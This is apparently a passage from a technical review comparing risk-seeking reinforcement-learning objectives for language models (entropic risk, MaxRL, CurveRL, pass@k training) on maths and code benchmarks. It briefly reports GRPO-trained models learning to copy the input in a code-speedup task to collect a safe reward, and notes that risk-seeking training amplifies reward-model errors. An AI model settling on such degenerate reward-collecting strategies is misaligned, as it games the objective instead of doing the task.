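Researchers had used risk-seeking for exploration before. Maddison and colleagues tested it in a grid world with a cliff. Ordinary policy gradients never solved the task, even with 64 agents, but agents with a higher β eventually did. Their method also copied promising runs partway through and dropped poor ones, so risk attitude was not the only difference. They warned that risk-seeking may not improve the mean. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) also supports risk-seeking, for teams of agents that each see only part of the situation, and describes it as a form of optimism that can lead to better local optima.

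*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example for language models. It extends log p to graded rewards by treating every reward level as a pass mark and averaging the log-probability of exceeding it. In a sampled group, the responses that exceed a given level share the credit for it equally. If three responses earn 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the first gets 0.2/3 = 0.07, the second gets 0.07 + 0.3/2 = 0.22, and the third gets 0.22 + 0.5 = 0.72. The best response gets more than three times the credit of the second, although its reward is only twice as high.

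In one of their experiments, a model with 1.7 billion parameters had to rewrite slow C++ programs to make them faster. An incorrect program earned 0 and a correct one earned a reward equal to its speedup, so copying the input earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO or RLOO, a similar method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward was just under 1. The model trained with the new method wrote more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. Its best of 1,024 attempts was 7.7 times as fast as the input on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO.

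The new method did better even on the mean, which RLOO was trained to maximize. Training on the mean had stopped at a poor solution, as in the three-action example. In a maze task, Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied how often the starting model found a shortest path, from about 1% of attempts down to 0.01%. The methods performed similarly when early successes were common, but those trained to maximize the mean failed to learn reliably when successes were very rare.

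This trap can occur only when some reward lies between the best and the worst. Right-or-wrong grading has no such reward, and a small enough ordinary gradient step on one prompt always raises that prompt's pass rate. The 100-action experiment therefore can't explain improvements on mathematics problems where the grader awards only 0 or 1.

### Results on mathematics problems

With such a grader, Jiang and colleagues' proposed risk-sensitive version of GRPO multiplies all the ordinary advantages for a prompt by the same number. At β = 2, that number is 1.23 if 2 of 8 responses are correct and 0.55 if 6 of 8 are.

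They trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on MATH500, which has 500 problems, and on five competition sets of 30 or 40 problems each. They sampled 1,024 solutions per competition problem and 32 per MATH500 problem. The table shows averages over all six sets for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@32 after it. Two of the rival methods, by Mahdavi and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, train for pass@k directly.

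| Method | 1.5B, DeepMath data | 7B, DeepMath data | 7B, DAPO data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.7 / 30.5 | 4.9 / 28.7 | 4.9 / 28.7 |
| GRPO | 21.4 / 37.5 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 24.5 / 40.0 |
| Risk-sensitive GRPO, β = 2 | 21.3 / 42.0 | 28.6 / 48.3 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 20.4 / 42.3 | 26.2 / 51.0 | 22.9 / 44.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | 20.9 / 41.2 | 26.3 / 49.8 | 24.4 / 45.8 |

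Risk-seeking training improved pass@32 by 3 to 4.5 points over GRPO in these runs. Each time, at least one competing method had an even higher pass@32 but lower average accuracy. The slopes of the training objectives may explain this difference. The competing methods trained for pass@4, whose slope is 3.43 at p = 0.05 but only 0.0005 at p = 0.95, so they learned almost nothing from easy prompts. Entropic risk at β = 2 still has a slope of 0.45 at p = 0.95.

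A third competing method, by Walder and Karkhanis, gives each response credit for how much it raises the best reward in random subsets of the group. On the 1.5B model it scored 16.7 and 36.6, below GRPO on both measures. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low scores to its lack of negative advantages, which made the model's outputs lose variety quickly. Subtracting a fixed baseline would produce negative advantages without changing the average gradient, so this result is weak evidence against pass@k as a training objective.

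The gains in pass@1 are less certain. Each competition set counts as much as MATH500 in the average, so a 2-point gain could come from solving about four more problems in one of the small sets. The results table has no error bars for repeated training runs. The baseline also appears to be GRPO without division by the standard deviation, so the comparison is with training on mean reward rather than with GRPO's usual objective.

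The risk-sensitive version had mixed results at large k. On three of the five models, it did better than both GRPO and the untrained model when k exceeded 256, and GRPO did worse than the untrained model. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the risk-sensitive version did not beat the untrained model at high k. Llama's score on MATH500 fell even at k = 32, from 89.6% before training to 83.8% after. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the best policy was too far from the starting point in these cases.

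Later work supports the idea that weighting matters. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with several methods that differed only in their prompt weights. Averaged over five sets of problems, pass@1 rose from 12.5% before training to 16.1% with GRPO, 16.9% with MaxRL and 17.1% with CurveRL, their own method. Pass@64 fell from 33.8% to 32.6% with GRPO, but rose to 37.7% with MaxRL and 39.9% with CurveRL. CurveRL weights a prompt with pass rate p by the density of recent prompts' pass rates near p, divided by the fraction of them at or below p, so the weights adapt as the model improves.

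*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also found that MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four sets of problems for two model sizes. With a perfect checker, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to do as well as GRPO.

The benefit may take time to appear. When a 360-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of grade-school problems, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL learned more slowly at first, overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at 50. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for only 80 steps, which may be why it found little difference between dividing by the standard deviation, dividing by the mean and not dividing at all.

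### Why does it help?

On mathematics problems, a different optimum is probably not the main reason risk-seeking training improves pass@k. Ignoring the KL penalty, a model that always answers correctly would maximize every objective here, and these models are far from that. Limited capacity could still force a model to give up accuracy on some prompts to gain it on others. But if the model had only traded average accuracy for pass@k, its pass@1 should be lower, and in several runs it was higher.

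The bandit explanation, that risk-seeking helps the model escape a poor solution, doesn't fit the results well either. If it were right, risk-seeking training should eventually earn more reward on the training problems. Jiang and colleagues found that as β increased, training reward grew more slowly, but more training problems were solved at least once. They also tried starting with a high β and then lowering it or switching to the mean. If risk-seeking were useful only for escaping early on, these schedules should have worked at least as well as a fixed β, but none achieved a higher pass@1 than a fixed β of 2.

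More weight on hard prompts fits the evidence better. Compared with GRPO, risk-sensitive training moved 8% of the competition problems from never solved to solved up to 40% of the time, and 3% went the other way. It also moved 3% from always solved to solved between 60% and 100% of the time, and 1% did the reverse. We would expect this pattern from weights that favor hard prompts at the expense of easy ones. The slower growth of training reward is also consistent with such weights. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it may reflect less overfitting, which could explain why accuracy on new problems sometimes improved.

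They also report that the trained model gave more distinct final answers, which they take as a sign of more diverse reasoning. But a competition problem normally has one correct answer, so the extra answers must be wrong. Counting different correct solutions would be a better test of diverse reasoning.

It is also unclear whether risk attitude causes the better exploration. Ren and colleagues attribute better exploration, and better results than GRPO, to risk-averse training. Their method bundles questions in a way that, on average, pushes toward higher mean accuracy, so their findings don't mathematically contradict those for risk-seeking training. Together, though, the findings show that beating GRPO is not enough to identify which risk attitude helps. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026), which varies β over the steps of a diffusion language model, uses more informative controls.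 One keeps each prompt's average weight unchanged, and another matches the overall size of the advantages to that of GRPO without the division.

Extra weight on hard prompts can also lower average accuracy. Let a measure how much improving accuracy on one prompt improves average accuracy over all prompts. For any set of weights w, the update raises average accuracy only if the average of w × a over prompts is positive. Barakat and colleagues derive this condition for pass@k. If a is negative for the hardest prompts, steep weights such as those of pass@8 are more likely to lower average accuracy than the mild weights of entropic risk at β = 2.

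No weighting helps if the model never succeeds. With a pass rate of 0.1% and 16 responses per group, 98% of groups contain no correct answer and so give no training signal. Risk-seeking training gives more weight to the rare successes that sampling happens to produce, which makes later successes more likely, but it does not search for new approaches.

The same limit applies when the goal is a single excellent result. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) keeps training a model on one open problem, such as writing a faster program, and uses the entropic objective because only the best solution matters. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), that method weights the sampled solutions by exp(β × reward) and sets β so that the weights have a KL divergence of log 2 from equal weights. Discarding half the group and weighting the rest equally would give the same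 divergence. β therefore adjusts to the scale of the rewards. *CURIO* (2026), which builds on this approach, warns that a larger β may reduce exploration of promising directions that currently score poorly, and adds a separate bonus for unpredictable choices.

All of this assumes that a high reward means a good answer. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) points out that choosing the best of N responses with a reward model depends on the upper tail of its scores, and that overrated responses collect in that tail if the scores are imperfect. Risk-seeking training would therefore reinforce the reward model's mistakes more strongly than training on the mean reward would.
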